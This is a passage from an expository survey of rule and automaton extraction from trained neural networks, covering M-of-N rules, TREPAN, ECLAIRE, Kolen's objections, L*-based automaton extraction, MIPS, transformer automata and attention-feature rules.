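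*x*₁*x*₂ ∨ *x*₁*x*₃ ∨ *x*₂*x*₃ ∨ *x*₁*x*₄*x*₅*x*₆ ∨ *x*₂*x*₄*x*₅*x*₆.

The M-of-N algorithm has six steps:

1. **Cluster.** It groups similar weights until no two groups are closer than 0.25. Here the three large weights form one group and the three small weights form another.
2. **Average.** It replaces each weight with its group's average, 4.0 or 1.0. This is where the rule first departs from the unit. The combination of *x*₃ with the three small inputs now reaches 7.0, so the unit wrongly comes on.
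3. **Eliminate.** It drops any group that can never affect whether the unit is on. The small weights survive this test because they can raise a total from 4.0 to 7.0. The algorithm then goes through the training examples and drops any group that makes no difference to them. If no training example has exactly one large input on together with all three small ones, the small weights go. The unit is now right again about *x*₃ but wrong about *x*₁ and *x*₂, which can no longer switch it on with the help of the small inputs.
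4. **Retrain the bias.** It keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the threshold by backpropagation. Any threshold between 4 and 8 gives the same answers here.
5. **Write the rule.** The unit comes on if 4.0 times the number of active inputs among *x*₁, *x*₂ and *x*₃ exceeds the threshold.
6. **Simplify.** The unit comes on if at least two of *x*₁, *x*₂ and *x*₃ are on.

The result is much easier to read than the exact formula, and it agrees with the unit on 62 of the 64 possible inputs (97%). Step 3 dropped the small weights only after checking that this didn't change the output on any training example, so the two errors would appear only on new data.

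Eliminating weights can also be harmless. Towell and Shavlik, in *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks*, give an example with three weights of about 6.1, four of about 1.1 and a threshold of 10.9. One large weight and all four small ones total only 10.5, so the small weights never affect whether the unit reaches its threshold.

Another error comes from treating units as fully on or off. Towell and Shavlik's units had a smooth output curve. If our unit had one too, *x*₁ with the three small inputs would put it 0.15 above its threshold, and it would pass 0.54 to the next layer. The method counts this output as 1. Towell and Shavlik accepted that some errors are unavoidable unless the rules copy each unit exactly, and blamed most of them on the combined effect of many small weights that the rules leave out.

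### Results on DNA

Towell and Shavlik tested the algorithm on two problems in molecular biology. The first was to recognise promoters, short stretches of DNA where an enzyme binds to start expressing a gene. They had 53 promoters and 53 other sequences, each 57 bases long. The starting rules were so strict that they recognised none of the promoters. The second was to find splice junctions, the boundaries between DNA that a cell keeps when it makes a protein and DNA that it cuts out.

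For promoters, the algorithm reduced a network with about 3,000 connections to nine rules. One requires two binding sites, and each site has four alternative rules. The simplest of these eight are easy to read, such as one that requires at least three of five listed bases. But five are still weighted sums with a threshold, because the algorithm leaves a rule in that form if simplifying it would take more than five rules. Towell and Shavlik called the set "somewhat murky", though far clearer than the network. The set did show something about the biology, since the network had learned to ignore the starting rules' conditions on the twist of the DNA. A program that revised the rules directly, without a network, also dropped those conditions.

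For both problems, the rules were about as accurate as the network on examples it had not seen. On the training examples, they gave the same answer as the network 99% of the time for promoters and 93% for splice junctions. A limited search for sufficient sets of inputs produced more than 300 rules for each problem, and those rules agreed with the network 87% of the time for promoters and 86% for splice junctions.

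These averages cover both the network's correct answers, which the M-of-N rules reproduced well, and its mistakes, which they reproduced poorly. When the network was wrong, the rules agreed with it only 10% of the time for promoters and 31% for splice junctions.

Towell and Shavlik attributed this to overfitting. They argued that the network had learned accidental patterns in its training examples and that extraction removed some of them. They found support for this in an artificial problem with only 432 possible cases, which let them check every answer. Starting from flawed rules, they trained networks on larger and larger samples until all 432 answers were right. In all but one of the conditions they plotted, the extracted rules got every answer right with fewer training examples than the network needed. The network was already perfect on its training examples, but its small weights caused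 errors on other cases. Dropping small weights can therefore make rules more accurate but less faithful to the network.

### Growing a tree from the network's answers

The M-of-N algorithm needs a network with a suitable structure. Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* introduced TREPAN, which needs only a model that produces an output for any input. TREPAN builds a decision tree that approximates those outputs.

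An ordinary program for learning decision trees has few examples to work with near the bottom of the tree, because each question divides them between two branches. TREPAN can create more by generating random inputs that satisfy all the conditions leading to a given branch and labelling them with the network's answers. It bases the random values on the training data to avoid generating mostly inputs that would never occur.

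TREPAN also chooses which branch to extend next. It gives each branch the score

(share of inputs that reach the branch) × (1 − fidelity on those inputs).

Suppose 40% of inputs reach one branch, where the tree's fidelity is 90%, and 10% reach another, where its fidelity is 50%. The scores are 0.04 (0.4 × 0.1) and 0.05 (0.1 × 0.5), so TREPAN extends the second branch first. To form a question, it finds the most informative single condition and then tries adding others to make an M-of-N test. It stops extending a branch when the network almost certainly gives the same answer for every input that reaches it, and it stops altogether when the tree reaches a size the user chose.

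In *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, Craven (1996) tested TREPAN on six classification tasks, limiting each tree to 31 questions. The table compares TREPAN's trees with trees that C4.5, a standard program, learned directly from the data. All accuracy and fidelity scores are for unseen examples.

| Task | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity | Questions: C4.5 / TREPAN |
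|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.4% | 93.1% | 94.1% | 153.3 / 9.0 |
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 74.6% | 83.2% | 96.0% | 15.5 / 10.7 |
| Stress in English words | 87.2% | 80.9% | 83.9% | 91.0% | 87.8 / 26.2 |
| Promoters | 90.6% | 85.0% | 87.4% | 89.1% | 7.0 / 11.7 |
| Telephone faults | 65.3% | 60.7% | 63.3% | 89.3% | 35.0 / 9.5 |
| Party of US representatives | 92.2% | 89.7% | 91.3% | 96.8% | 11.2 / 11.5 |

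TREPAN's trees were more accurate than C4.5's on every task, and the difference was statistically significant on four. On the telephone task, a tree with about ten questions imitated a combination of 20 networks with over 10,000 weights and biases in total. But counting questions can make a tree look simpler than it is. For promoters, each of TREPAN's questions listed nine features on average, while C4.5's listed one.

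We can also use the table to estimate how well the trees reproduced the networks' mistakes. Four of the tasks have only two possible answers, so whenever tree and network disagree, exactly one of them is right. For promoters, they disagree on 10.9% of examples, and the network is 3.2 percentage points more accurate. So the network alone is right on about 7% of examples, and the tree alone on about 4%. Since the network is wrong on 9.4%, the tree repeats about 59% of its mistakes. The same calculation gives 58% for protein-coding DNA, 85% for the representatives and 91% for heart disease. These figures are better than those for the M-of-N rules, but overall fidelity still overstates how well the trees reproduce mistakes. For example, the protein-coding tree has 94% fidelity but misses about two in five of the network's mistakes.

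Craven designed TREPAN on the assumption that concise rules with perfect fidelity often don't exist. A user can usually get higher fidelity by allowing a larger tree, but the tree will be harder to read.

### Networks with more layers

Unit-by-unit extraction gets harder as layers are added, because the method has to combine the rules for each layer with those for the next. *DeepRED*, by Zilke, Loza Mencía and Janssen, presents a method for networks with several hidden layers. It starts with rules that connect the last hidden layer to the output, then replaces each condition in those rules with rules about the previous layer, and so on back to the input.

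Tracing a rule back through a network's layers can produce too many rules, because the alternatives multiply. Suppose a rule has three conditions, each of which can be met in four ways. Replacing each condition with one of the ways to meet it gives 4³ = 64 rules. If each way has two conditions, each of the 64 rules has six. If each of those can also be met in four ways, going back another layer gives 64 × 4⁶ = 262,144 rules.

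*Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik, 2021) introduced a method called ECLAIRE that avoids this. For each hidden layer, ECLAIRE learns rules that predict the network's answer from the activity in that layer. For each of these rules, it then learns new rules that predict directly from the network's inputs whether all the original rule's conditions hold. This adds a few rules for each original rule instead of multiplying them. The final rules from all the layers vote on the answer.

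They compared ECLAIRE with an improved version of DeepRED and with a simple black-box method, which labels the training inputs with the network's answers and learns a tree from them. The table gives fidelity and the average number of rules.

| Task | Hidden layers | DeepRED, improved | ECLAIRE | Black-box method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial task | 3 | 88.1%; 9,150 rules | 91.4%; 87 rules | 53.0%; 1 rule |
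| Breast cancer, first task | 2 | 92.3%; 4,141 | 94.7%; 48 | 93.0%; 22 |
| Breast cancer, second task | 2 | 89.3%; 599 | 89.4%; 30 | 89.3%; 13 |
| Particle physics, MAGIC | 3 | 81.0%; 5,143 | 87.4%; 396 | 85.4%; 58 |
| Particle physics, MiniBooNE | 5 | 86.4%; 263 | 94.6%; 1,485 | 94.1%; 151 |
| Letter recognition | 2 | 4.1%; 16,203 | 55.7%; 1,219 | 60.3%; 468 |

ECLAIRE is clearly better than DeepRED, which did little better than guessing on the 26 letters. On the two cancer tasks and the two physics tasks, ECLAIRE's fidelity is at most two points higher than the black-box method's, and it uses between two and ten times as many rules. On the letters, it does worse than the black-box method. A version of ECLAIRE that also used the raw inputs raised fidelity on the letters to 64.7%, but needed over 1,800 rules.

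Looking inside the network made a big difference only on the artificial task. The input is ten numbers between 0 and 1, and the right answer is "yes" if exactly one of the first two is above one half. Neither number is informative without the other, so a program that looks for one good question at a time finds no useful first question. The hidden layers had already combined the two numbers, and ECLAIRE could use the result.

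Even so, ECLAIRE missed a much better description. Four short rules define the task, one for each combination of the first two numbers being above or below one half. The network gave the right answer on 96.6% of test examples, so these four rules have a fidelity of 96.6%, compared with 91.4% for ECLAIRE's 87 rules. A network may therefore have a short, faithful description even when an extraction method scores low.

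It is also debatable how far ECLAIRE's rules describe the network's internal steps. The method uses the activity of hidden units but not their weights, and it connects each layer directly to the input. The finished rules refer only to inputs and outputs, so high fidelity would show only that they fit the network's behaviour.

### Rules for each layer of an image network

A more direct test of unit-by-unit extraction is to look for rules for individual units and see how good they can get. Odense and d'Avila Garcez (2020), in *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks*, did this for networks that recognise images. For each unit they studied, they turned its activity and that of its inputs into yes-or-no statements by choosing cut-off values. They then searched for the M-of-N rule that minimised

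error + *β* × complexity,

where a larger *β* favours simpler rules. They based complexity on the length of the rule when written as a DNF, on a logarithmic scale from 0 for a single condition to 1 for the longest possible M-of-N rule.

One unit in the first layer of a network for recognising clothes takes input from a patch of 25 pixels. The most accurate rule for this unit requires at least five of 13 conditions to hold and has a complexity of about 0.49. A rule requiring three of four conditions has a complexity of about 0.14 but makes 1.7 times as many errors, and a rule with a single condition makes over five times as many.

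Their main experiment used four-layer networks that recognise handwritten digits. The first two layers are convolutional, meaning that each unit takes input from a small patch of the image or of the previous layer. The third has 128 units, each connected to everything in the second, and the last outputs the digit. In a version whose units had an S-shaped output curve, rules for the second layer had an error of 6.6% at a complexity of 0.18. Rules for the third layer were never accurate enough to be satisfactory, however complex they became. Rules for the last layer reached 98.7% accuracy at a complexity of only 0.06, and some accurate ones mentioned just three of the 128 units.

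Odense and d'Avila Garcez suggest that units in the third layer have many inputs that each have little effect but together have a large one. An M-of-N rule has to leave most of them out or become very long. The small weights in the six-input unit cause the same problem on a smaller scale.

Deeper layers aren't always harder to describe with rules. In a small network that rated cars, rules for the first hidden layer were 90.3% accurate at a complexity of 0.131, while rules for the second were 98.6% accurate at 0.069. The training method also matters. When the researchers trained the first three layers of the digit network to compress and reconstruct images before adding the last layer, they found no accurate rules for the last layer at any complexity, although the paper's abstract lists such networks among the successes.

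These scores also test the rules for one layer at a time, using correct inputs from the network. In a complete set of rules, each layer's rules would have to use the output of the previous layer's rules as input. If a rule depends on five conditions that are each wrong 6.6% of the time, and the errors are independent, all five are right only 71% of the time.

Odense and d'Avila Garcez concluded that rule extraction may be impossible as a general way to explain a network's internal logic, but useful for explaining parts of it. The evidence supports the second claim better than the first, because they tried only M-of-N rules with one cut-off per input, and their search could have missed better rules.

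They also replaced the last layer of a digit network with its rules and tested it on 1,000 images altered to fool the network. The network got all of them wrong, while the rules got 376 right. The rules were more robust, but their fidelity on these images was therefore at most 62.4%, even though they had matched the layer almost perfectly on ordinary digits.

### Does fidelity conflict with accuracy?

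This is a case of the fidelity-accuracy dilemma, because the rules gained accuracy by departing from the network. Zhou encountered the dilemma with an extraction method that had two settings. One gave high fidelity and moderate accuracy, and the other gave high accuracy and moderate fidelity. Zhou therefore advised choosing between fidelity and accuracy according to the purpose of the rules.

One could reply that fidelity and accuracy usually rise together. TREPAN's trees were more accurate than C4.5's largely because they imitated accurate networks. Zhou's dilemma also wasn't yet the main obstacle in Craven's results, where most of the infidelity came from the limits of the trees. On the promoter task, the network was right and the tree wrong on about 7% of examples, and correcting those errors would have raised both scores. Such cases make up around 60% to 65% of the disagreements in all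 four tasks with two possible answers.

Zhou's advice is still right, because the remaining disagreements matter a lot to someone who wants to understand the network. Towell and Shavlik counted it a success that their rules could be more accurate than the network. That is a success for a biologist who wants to recognise promoters, but rules that leave out 90% of the network's failures are close to useless to someone who wants to know why it fails.

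### Is an imperfect rule list an explanation at all?

Cynthia Rudin makes a more fundamental objection in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. A rule list that agrees with a network on 90% of decisions is wrong about the other 10%, and a person affected by one of those decisions gets a false account of it. A list that always agreed with the network would make the network unnecessary, so Rudin recommends training a model that people can understand instead.

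A defender of extraction can answer the first point by proposing that we run the rules and the network on the same case and withhold the explanation if their answers differ. This check would prevent the most obvious errors, but agreement on a case doesn't show that the network reached its answer for the reason in the rule. The check would also often leave us without an explanation when we most want one. In the promoter experiment, we would have had to withhold the explanation for nine out of ten of the network's mistakes.

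The second point is less damaging. A short list of rules that matched the network perfectly would let someone understand the network's behaviour, whether or not anybody went on using the network. We might still have needed the network to find the list. On the heart disease task, the tree that C4.5 learned from the data was 74.6% accurate, while the tree that TREPAN extracted from a network was 83.2% accurate and had fewer questions.

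That advantage depends on the task and on the program used for comparison. On MiniBooNE, the larger of the two physics tasks, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues also learned rules directly from the data with C5.0, a successor to C4.5. C5.0 produced 114 rules that were 91.7% accurate, while ECLAIRE's 1,485 rules were 91.4% accurate. Someone who only wanted a readable classifier for that task would have had no reason to train a network.

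## Can a state machine be recovered from a recurrent network?

A feedforward network takes in a fixed set of inputs all at once, so a rule can list conditions on them. A recurrent network reads a sequence of any length, one symbol at a time, so a list of conditions on each symbol would never end. The natural rule description is a finite automaton. Kleene's theorem guarantees that one exists for any net of all-or-none units, but trained recurrent networks usually have graded units, so it isn't obvious that anything in them corresponds to an automaton's states.

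### A point that moves

A recurrent network keeps a list of numbers that depends on everything it has read so far. We can picture this list as a point in a space with one dimension for each number. When the network reads a symbol *x*ₜ, it calculates the new point from the old one:

*h*ₜ = *g*(*h*ₜ₋₁, *x*ₜ).

After the last symbol, the network accepts or rejects the string depending on where the point is.

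A made-up network can compute parity, meaning whether a string has an odd or even number of 1s, while storing only one number, *s*. It starts at *s* = 0.3. When it reads a 0, *s* becomes tanh(2*s*), and when it reads a 1, *s* becomes −tanh(2*s*), where tanh is an S-shaped function that squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. The network answers "odd" if *s* is negative and "even" otherwise. On the string 1011, *s* goes from 0.3 to −0.54, −0.79, 0.92 and −0.95, so the network correctly answers "odd" for three 1s. The size of *s* rises toward about 0.96 but never reaches it. In exact arithmetic, *s* therefore never repeats a value and can take infinitely many values as the string grows, although parity needs only two states.

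### From cells to states

In the early 1990s, Giles and colleagues suggested that a network trained on such a task gathers its points into well-separated clusters, one or more for each state of an automaton. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, describe the extraction method that Omlin and Giles published in 1996:

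1. Cut each dimension into equal intervals, which divides the space into cells.
2. From the starting point, feed the network each possible symbol and note which cell the next point falls in.
3. Do the same from each new cell, using the first point that reached it, until no new cells turn up.
4. Treat the cells as states, and merge any states that no further string can tell apart.

For the parity network, four equal cells are enough:

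| Cell | Range of *s* | Answer | Next cell after 0 | Next cell after 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 to −0.5 | odd | A | D |
| B | −0.5 to 0 | never reached | | |
| C (start) | 0 to 0.5 | even | D | A |
| D | 0.5 to 1 | even | D | A |

Cells C and D give the same answer and lead to the same cells, so they merge. The result is the two-state machine for parity, which matches the network on every string.

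Suppose we use just two cells instead, with the cut at 0.7. The starting point and both its successors, 0.54 and −0.54, fall in the lower cell, so the search stops at once. The extracted machine has one state and always outputs "even". It gives the wrong output for half of all strings, even though only the partition has changed.

Dividing each hidden value's range into many intervals is safer but soon becomes impractical. Omlin and Giles worked with networks of eight hidden values. Weiss and colleagues tried the method on networks with 50 or more, where even two intervals per value give at least 2⁵⁰ cells. After 1,000 seconds the extraction was still incomplete, often with more than 60,000 states, and the partial machines covered almost no strings of 1,000 symbols.

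### Kolen's objection

In *Fool's Gold* (1993), Kolen argued that the problem is not only a matter of choosing the right cells. In automata theory, two states are the same only if they lead to the same outputs for all possible future inputs. A cell groups points because they are close together, but small differences between them can grow and lead to different outputs.

One of Kolen's examples is a system that doubles a number at each step and drops the whole-number part. Its output is A, B or C, depending on which third of the range from 0 to 1 the number is in. Runs that start at 0.300 and 0.301 both produce A, B, A, B, C, B, A, B, but then the first produces C and the second produces A. The gap between the runs doubles at every step, so halving the width of the cells only postpones the split by one step.

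Recurrent networks can behave in this way too. Kolen started a network with three state units from 1,000 points inside a ball of radius 0.01. After 17 steps the points lay on both sides of the boundary between the network's two outputs, and by 50 steps they had spread over the whole region that the network can reach. An observer who records only which cell the state is in would see one state with different successors at different times, as if by chance, although the network is deterministic. Kolen thought it very difficult, and probably intractable, to tell a small machine with random transitions from a large one without them.

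A second objection concerns the kind of machine an observer finds. Kolen and Pollack (1993), in *Apparent Computational Complexity in Physical Systems*, imagined a white dot on a spinning bicycle wheel. At regular intervals, someone writes *r* if the dot is on the right half of the wheel and *l* if it is on the left. If the wheel turns once every ten observations, the record is five *r*'s, five *l*'s, and so on. A slower wheel gives longer runs, but the two runs in a turn never differ in length by more than one letter. To produce such pairs of runs for every speed, a machine must count the *r*'s and write a matching number of *l*'s, give or take one. A finite automaton can't do this because the count has no upper limit. The task needs a context-free grammar, a kind of rule system that can match opening and closing brackets.

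If the observer divides the same wheel into three regions instead of two, three runs must be equal, and even a context-free grammar is not enough. Kolen and Pollack concluded that a physical system's computational complexity depends on how someone measures the system, and is not an intrinsic property like mass. They applied this to the brain too, and considered questions about the mind's grammar or program fundamentally flawed.

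The wheel is an odd model for a trained network, though, because it has no output of its own. It has a "language" only after someone chooses the regions and pools the records from many speeds (or lets the speed of one wheel drift). A network that accepts or rejects strings has an output that doesn't depend on where we draw the cells. Kolen's own definition of a state then determines the smallest machine that produces this output, so the choice of cells affects only whether we find that machine. The objection about growing differences is more serious, because it implies that for some networks the smallest machine has infinitely many states.

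### When the states are really there

Casey (1996) proved in *The Dynamics of Discrete-Time Computation* that if a recurrent network performs a finite-state computation robustly, so that small disturbances don't upset it, its state space must be organised to mimic the states of the smallest automaton for that computation. According to *DTRNN based on sigmoid units*, a page from an online text on recurrent networks, each state of the automaton must have its own region. The regions don't overlap, each has a nonempty interior, and reading a symbol moves every point in one region into the region for the next state.

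The parity network meets these conditions. Its regions are "0.3 or more" and "−0.3 or less". Reading a symbol sends every point in either region to a value with magnitude at least 0.53, so we could change *s* by up to 0.2 at every step and the answer would still be right. Differences between points within a region may grow or shrink, but they never affect the output.

Casey's theorem is unusual because it lets us infer something about a network's internal structure from its behavior. A recurrent network that robustly matches an automaton must have the automaton's states and move between them as the automaton does, whereas a feedforward network can match a rule without containing anything that resembles the rule's conditions. Casey also showed that the method of Giles and colleagues will find the automaton if the cells are small enough.

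All this assumes that the network is robust, which training doesn't guarantee. Blair and Pollack (1995), in *Analysis of Dynamical Recognizers*, tested this assumption on the Tomita languages, seven sets of strings of 0s and 1s that researchers have used as a benchmark since the 1980s. The fourth, for example, contains every string without three 0s in a row. For each language, they trained a network with two state units. They then divided the state space into a grid and extracted a machine by separating accepted points from rejected ones, then splitting a region only when its points led to different regions. As the grid gets finer, the extracted machine should stay the same if the network is a finite automaton and keep growing if it isn't.

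| Network | States, 200 × 200 grid | States, 500 × 500 grid | Smallest automaton for the language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Language 2 | 341 | 881 | 3 |
| Language 4, training strings just learned | 2,052 | 7,248 | 4 |
| Language 4, after more training | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Language 6, training strings just learned | 7,123 | 39,200 | 3 |
| Language 6, after more training | 3 | 3 | 3 |

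Kolen was right about some networks and wrong about others. Three of the seven never settled into a finite automaton, even after 10,000 rounds of training, although they classified all their training strings correctly. Blair and Pollack suggested that a small network may find it easier to fit a few examples with a language that no finite automaton can describe. When a network did settle, the change was abrupt. Between rounds 371 and 372, the weights of the network for language 4 moved by a distance of only 0.004, and the extracted machine shrank from 2,564 states to four. Comparing two grid sizes can't prove that a machine has stopped growing, but the differences here are large enough to be convincing.

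Kolen allowed one exception to the argument, for an engineer who trains a network only to obtain an automaton and then throws the network away. That engineer needn't care whether the two work alike. This is Zhou's distinction between the two purposes of rule extraction.

### Asking the network questions

Weiss and colleagues avoided choosing the cells in advance by using L\*, an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987. L\* learns an automaton by asking a teacher two kinds of question. In a membership query, it asks whether a string belongs to the language. In an equivalence query, it proposes an automaton and asks whether that automaton is correct. If it isn't, the teacher must supply a string on which the automaton fails.

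For parity, L\* first queries the empty string, which has no 1s, and the answer is "even". It then queries 0 ("even") and 1 ("odd"). The string 1 gets a different answer from the empty string, so it needs a second state. The strings 10 ("odd") and 11 ("even") fit the two existing states, so L\* outputs the two-state machine as its hypothesis.

A trained network can easily answer membership queries, because we only have to run it on the string. It can't answer equivalence queries, so Weiss and colleagues used a second, rough automaton, made from cells in the network's state space, to look for mistakes in the proposed one:

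1. Begin with the whole state space as a single cell.
2. Feed strings to the network, shortest first, and follow each one through both the cells and the proposed automaton.
3. If the network and the proposed automaton give different answers for a string, return that string to L\* as a counterexample.
4. If two strings end in the same cell but in different states of the proposed automaton, find an ending that the automaton treats differently after each string. Run the network on both extended strings.
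5. If the network disagrees with the automaton on either of them, that string is a counterexample. If it agrees on both, the cell was too coarse, so split it and begin again at step 2.
6. Stop when no conflict remains or time runs out.

Every counterexample is a string on which the network and the automaton differ, and every state in the final automaton is there because some string required it. This answers much of the objection that the cells are arbitrary, because the network's outputs now determine where to split the space.

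The method took under two seconds to recover the right automaton from each network trained on one of the seven Tomita languages. Weiss and colleagues then generated random automata, trained networks on their languages, and tried to recover the automata from the networks. In 36 of 54 cases, they recovered exactly the original language. For networks trained on the languages of ten-state automata with three symbols, the extracted machines had a fidelity of at least 99.8%, even on strings of 1,000 symbols.

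The method also exposed errors that ordinary testing had missed. One network had learned to recognise simple email addresses and scored 100% on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings. Within seconds, the method found that the network also accepted *25.net*, *5x.nem* and *2hs.net*, none of which contains an @ sign. Random sampling for 400 seconds found no such strings. The network's behaviour was apparently too irregular for any small automaton to fit. After three minutes, L\* had proposed a machine with 134 states whose answers on the training strings were little better than chance.

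Another pair of networks had learned to recognise balanced brackets, which no finite automaton can do to unlimited depth. With each counterexample, L\* built an automaton that handled one more level of nesting, up to eight. The final automaton extracted from each network agreed with the network on 99.98% of the training strings, but further counterexamples could have produced a larger one. One of the last counterexamples was an unbalanced string that the network wrongly accepted.

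Later work has varied both the search and the kind of machine. Merrill and Tsilivis (2022), in *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging*, also obtained faithful automata for all the Tomita languages, by merging states. *Learning of Tree Automata applied to Neural Language Acceptors* (2026) uses tree automata, which read branching structures instead of strings and so are better suited to nested brackets. *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* (2026) deals with automata that write an output as they read.

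### Can anyone check that the two agree?

Even when the search by Weiss and colleagues finds no conflict, the automaton and the network may still differ on an untested string. *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* (2020) notes that a computer can compare two deterministic automata quickly, in the sense used for Wurm's result on checking rules. Comparing an automaton with a recurrent network is far harder.

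Marzouk and de la Higuera (2020), in *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks*, proved that no program can always decide whether a finite state machine and a recurrent network of ReLU units with unlimited precision assign the same probability to every string. Such a network can simulate any Turing machine because a single number with unlimited digits can hold any amount of information. For the proof, they built a network that simulates a Turing machine while reading strings of one repeated letter. As long as the Turing machine keeps running, the network gives a string of *n* letters the probability 1/2ⁿ⁺¹, as does an automaton with a single state. The network and the automaton therefore agree on every string if and only if the Turing machine never halts, and no program can decide that in every case.

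Limiting the comparison to strings up to a given length makes the question decidable, but no method can answer it quickly for every network. Unlike Wurm's result, this one doesn't depend on the common belief about satisfiability.

Real computers have limited precision, so a real network has finitely many states, and we could in principle compare it with an automaton exhaustively. Marzouk and de la Higuera show that this doesn't help much in the worst case. It is NP-hard to decide whether the two probabilities ever differ by more than some amount on strings up to a given length, even for networks that need just two bits for each number. Like the results on rules for feedforward networks, these results concern the hardest cases, and a robust network may be easy to check. We could prove in one line that our parity machine is correct, because we know the regions.

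### From states to programs

An automaton is often a clumsy way to describe a simple procedure. To add up a list of numbers, an automaton would need a separate state for every possible total, while a program needs one variable. *Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) therefore introduces MIPS, a system that turns small recurrent networks into Python code.

MIPS first searches for the smallest network that learns the task perfectly. It then collects the points that the network visits in its state space and tries to convert them to whole numbers or bits. If the points on one dimension are 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7, for example, all the gaps are multiples of 1.5, so subtracting 0.2 and dividing by 1.5 gives 1, 2, 4 and 5. MIPS can then write the network's update as a table of whole numbers or bits and look for the shortest formula that fits it.

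For a network that adds two binary numbers, the points formed four tight clusters, which MIPS represented as two bits, the output digit and the carry. The resulting program uses the method children learn at school, and Michaud and colleagues verified with a proof tool that it correctly adds binary numbers of any length.

Michaud and colleagues tried MIPS on 62 tasks, and it solved 32. GPT-4 Turbo, a language model, solved 30 when asked to write programs from examples, but MIPS solved 13 that GPT-4 Turbo did not. The failures are more informative about extraction, because the study excluded every task that its networks could not learn perfectly. In all 30 failures, a network had perfect test accuracy on a task with a simple description, but MIPS did not find a correct program. For instance, it succeeded with running totals modulo 3 but failed with modulo 4 to 8.

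They identified two main causes. In some networks, the points are close to a grid but noisy, so a few entries in the table are wrong and no short formula fits, though a person can often still see the right one. Other networks don't use separate states. A network that had to report which number had occurred most often so far kept track with continuously varying quantities, so MIPS had nothing to round off. A better method might solve the first problem, while the second is the kind that Kolen had in mind.

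Another of their examples, a network that adds the last five numbers, shows how much the choice of coordinates matters. Without its simplifying steps, MIPS turned this network into a program with five entangled variables and constants such as 190, 472 and 480. With those steps, it produced a program that stores the last five numbers and adds them. Both programs give the right sums, and the first is closer to the numbers in the trained network, but only the second is useful to a reader.

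Even a readable program of this kind describes only how the network's state changes from one symbol to the next. The network computes each update through several layers of units, and the formula that replaces those layers doesn't show how they work.

### Automata from transformers

Most current language models are transformers, which have no state that they update symbol by symbol. A transformer processes all the positions in a text together, and parts called attention heads move information between positions, so it isn't clear what should count as a state in a transformer.

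Two groups extracted automata from transformers in 2024. Zhang, Wei and Sun (2024), in *Automata Extraction from Transformers*, modelled how the transformer's internal summary of a string changes as the string gets longer, then applied the method of Weiss and colleagues to that model. They acknowledged that the model's steps are a simulation, since the transformer itself makes no such transitions. Adriaensen and Maene (2024), in *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples*, considered the intermediate model unnecessary. They used the transformer's activity just before its output as the state, and extracted Moore machines, which are automata with a label on each state.

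Adriaensen and Maene trained three small one-layer transformers on each of seven languages, using strings of 32 symbols, and tested them on strings of 100. For five of the languages, they recovered the correct machine from all three transformers. One of these five languages describes someone walking back and forth along a row of three squares. The transformers got only 95% of the last ten positions right on this language, but the extracted machines were all correct, so they reproduced none of the transformers' mistakes.

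The transformers failed to learn parity, which our recurrent network tracks with a single number. On average they made their first error after about 17 symbols, and near the end of the long strings they did no better than guessing. The extracted machines also did no better than guessing when predicting the transformers' answers there. Other researchers have proved that some transformers can represent parity, so the difficulty lies in learning it from examples.

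*Characterizing the Expressivity of Fixed-Precision Transformer Language Models* (2025) looked for an automaton's states inside transformers. The transformers learned two regular languages perfectly, and a simple classifier could read the state of the corresponding automaton from their internal activity. On a third language, the best transformer predicted 98.3% of symbols acceptably. An automaton for that language would have seemed an excellent description of the transformer on most strings, even though the automaton's states were mixed together in the transformer's internal activity.

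## Can rules be extracted from a language model?

Researchers have extracted automata only from small transformers that learned artificial languages with known rules. Extraction from such transformers is improving. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) rewrote small transformers as programs in RASP, a family of languages whose operations mirror those of a transformer. They then searched each program for a small part that was sufficient on its own. This part was often short and readable when the transformer also worked on longer inputs than it was trained on.

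A language model learns from ordinary text, and nobody knows in advance what its program should look like. So far, researchers have extracted rules only for small pieces of such models or for particular aspects of their output.

### Attention heads and features

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers, or vector. Its feed-forward layers process each position separately. To bring in information from other positions, an attention head compares the vector *x*ₜ at the current position with the vector *x*ᵢ at every position up to that point. Each comparison gives a score, and the head turns the scores into attention weights that add up to 1:

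*s*ₜᵢ = (*Qx*ₜ) · (*Kx*ᵢ), *a*ₜᵢ = exp(*s*ₜᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*s*ₜⱼ), *y*ₜ = Σᵢ *a*ₜᵢ *Vx*ᵢ.

*Q*, *K* and *V* are tables of learned weights, named for "query", "key" and "value". The query comes from the current token, and the keys come from the tokens it is compared with. The output *y*ₜ combines information from all these tokens, and those with higher scores contribute more.

The individual numbers in a vector rarely mean anything clear. Researchers therefore train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), an auxiliary network that learns to write each vector as a sum of a few features from a long list:

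*x* ≈ Σⱼ *f*ⱼ *d*ⱼ.

Here *d*ⱼ is the direction of feature *j*, and *f*ⱼ is its activation, which is zero for most features at any one time. One feature might be active on the names of Canadian cities.

### From pairs of features to rules

Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, used SAEs to turn an attention head into rules. They trained one SAE on the head's output and asked what makes one of its output features, with direction *u*, active. Writing the head's inputs as features too gives an answer in terms of two kinds of score, which anyone can calculate from the weights:

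- The value score of feature *k*, (*Vd*ₖ) · *u*, is how strongly *k* promotes the output feature when the head attends to a token where *k* is active.
- The attention score of a pair, (*Qd*_q) · (*Kd*ₖ), is how strongly feature *q* on the current token draws attention to a token with feature *k*.

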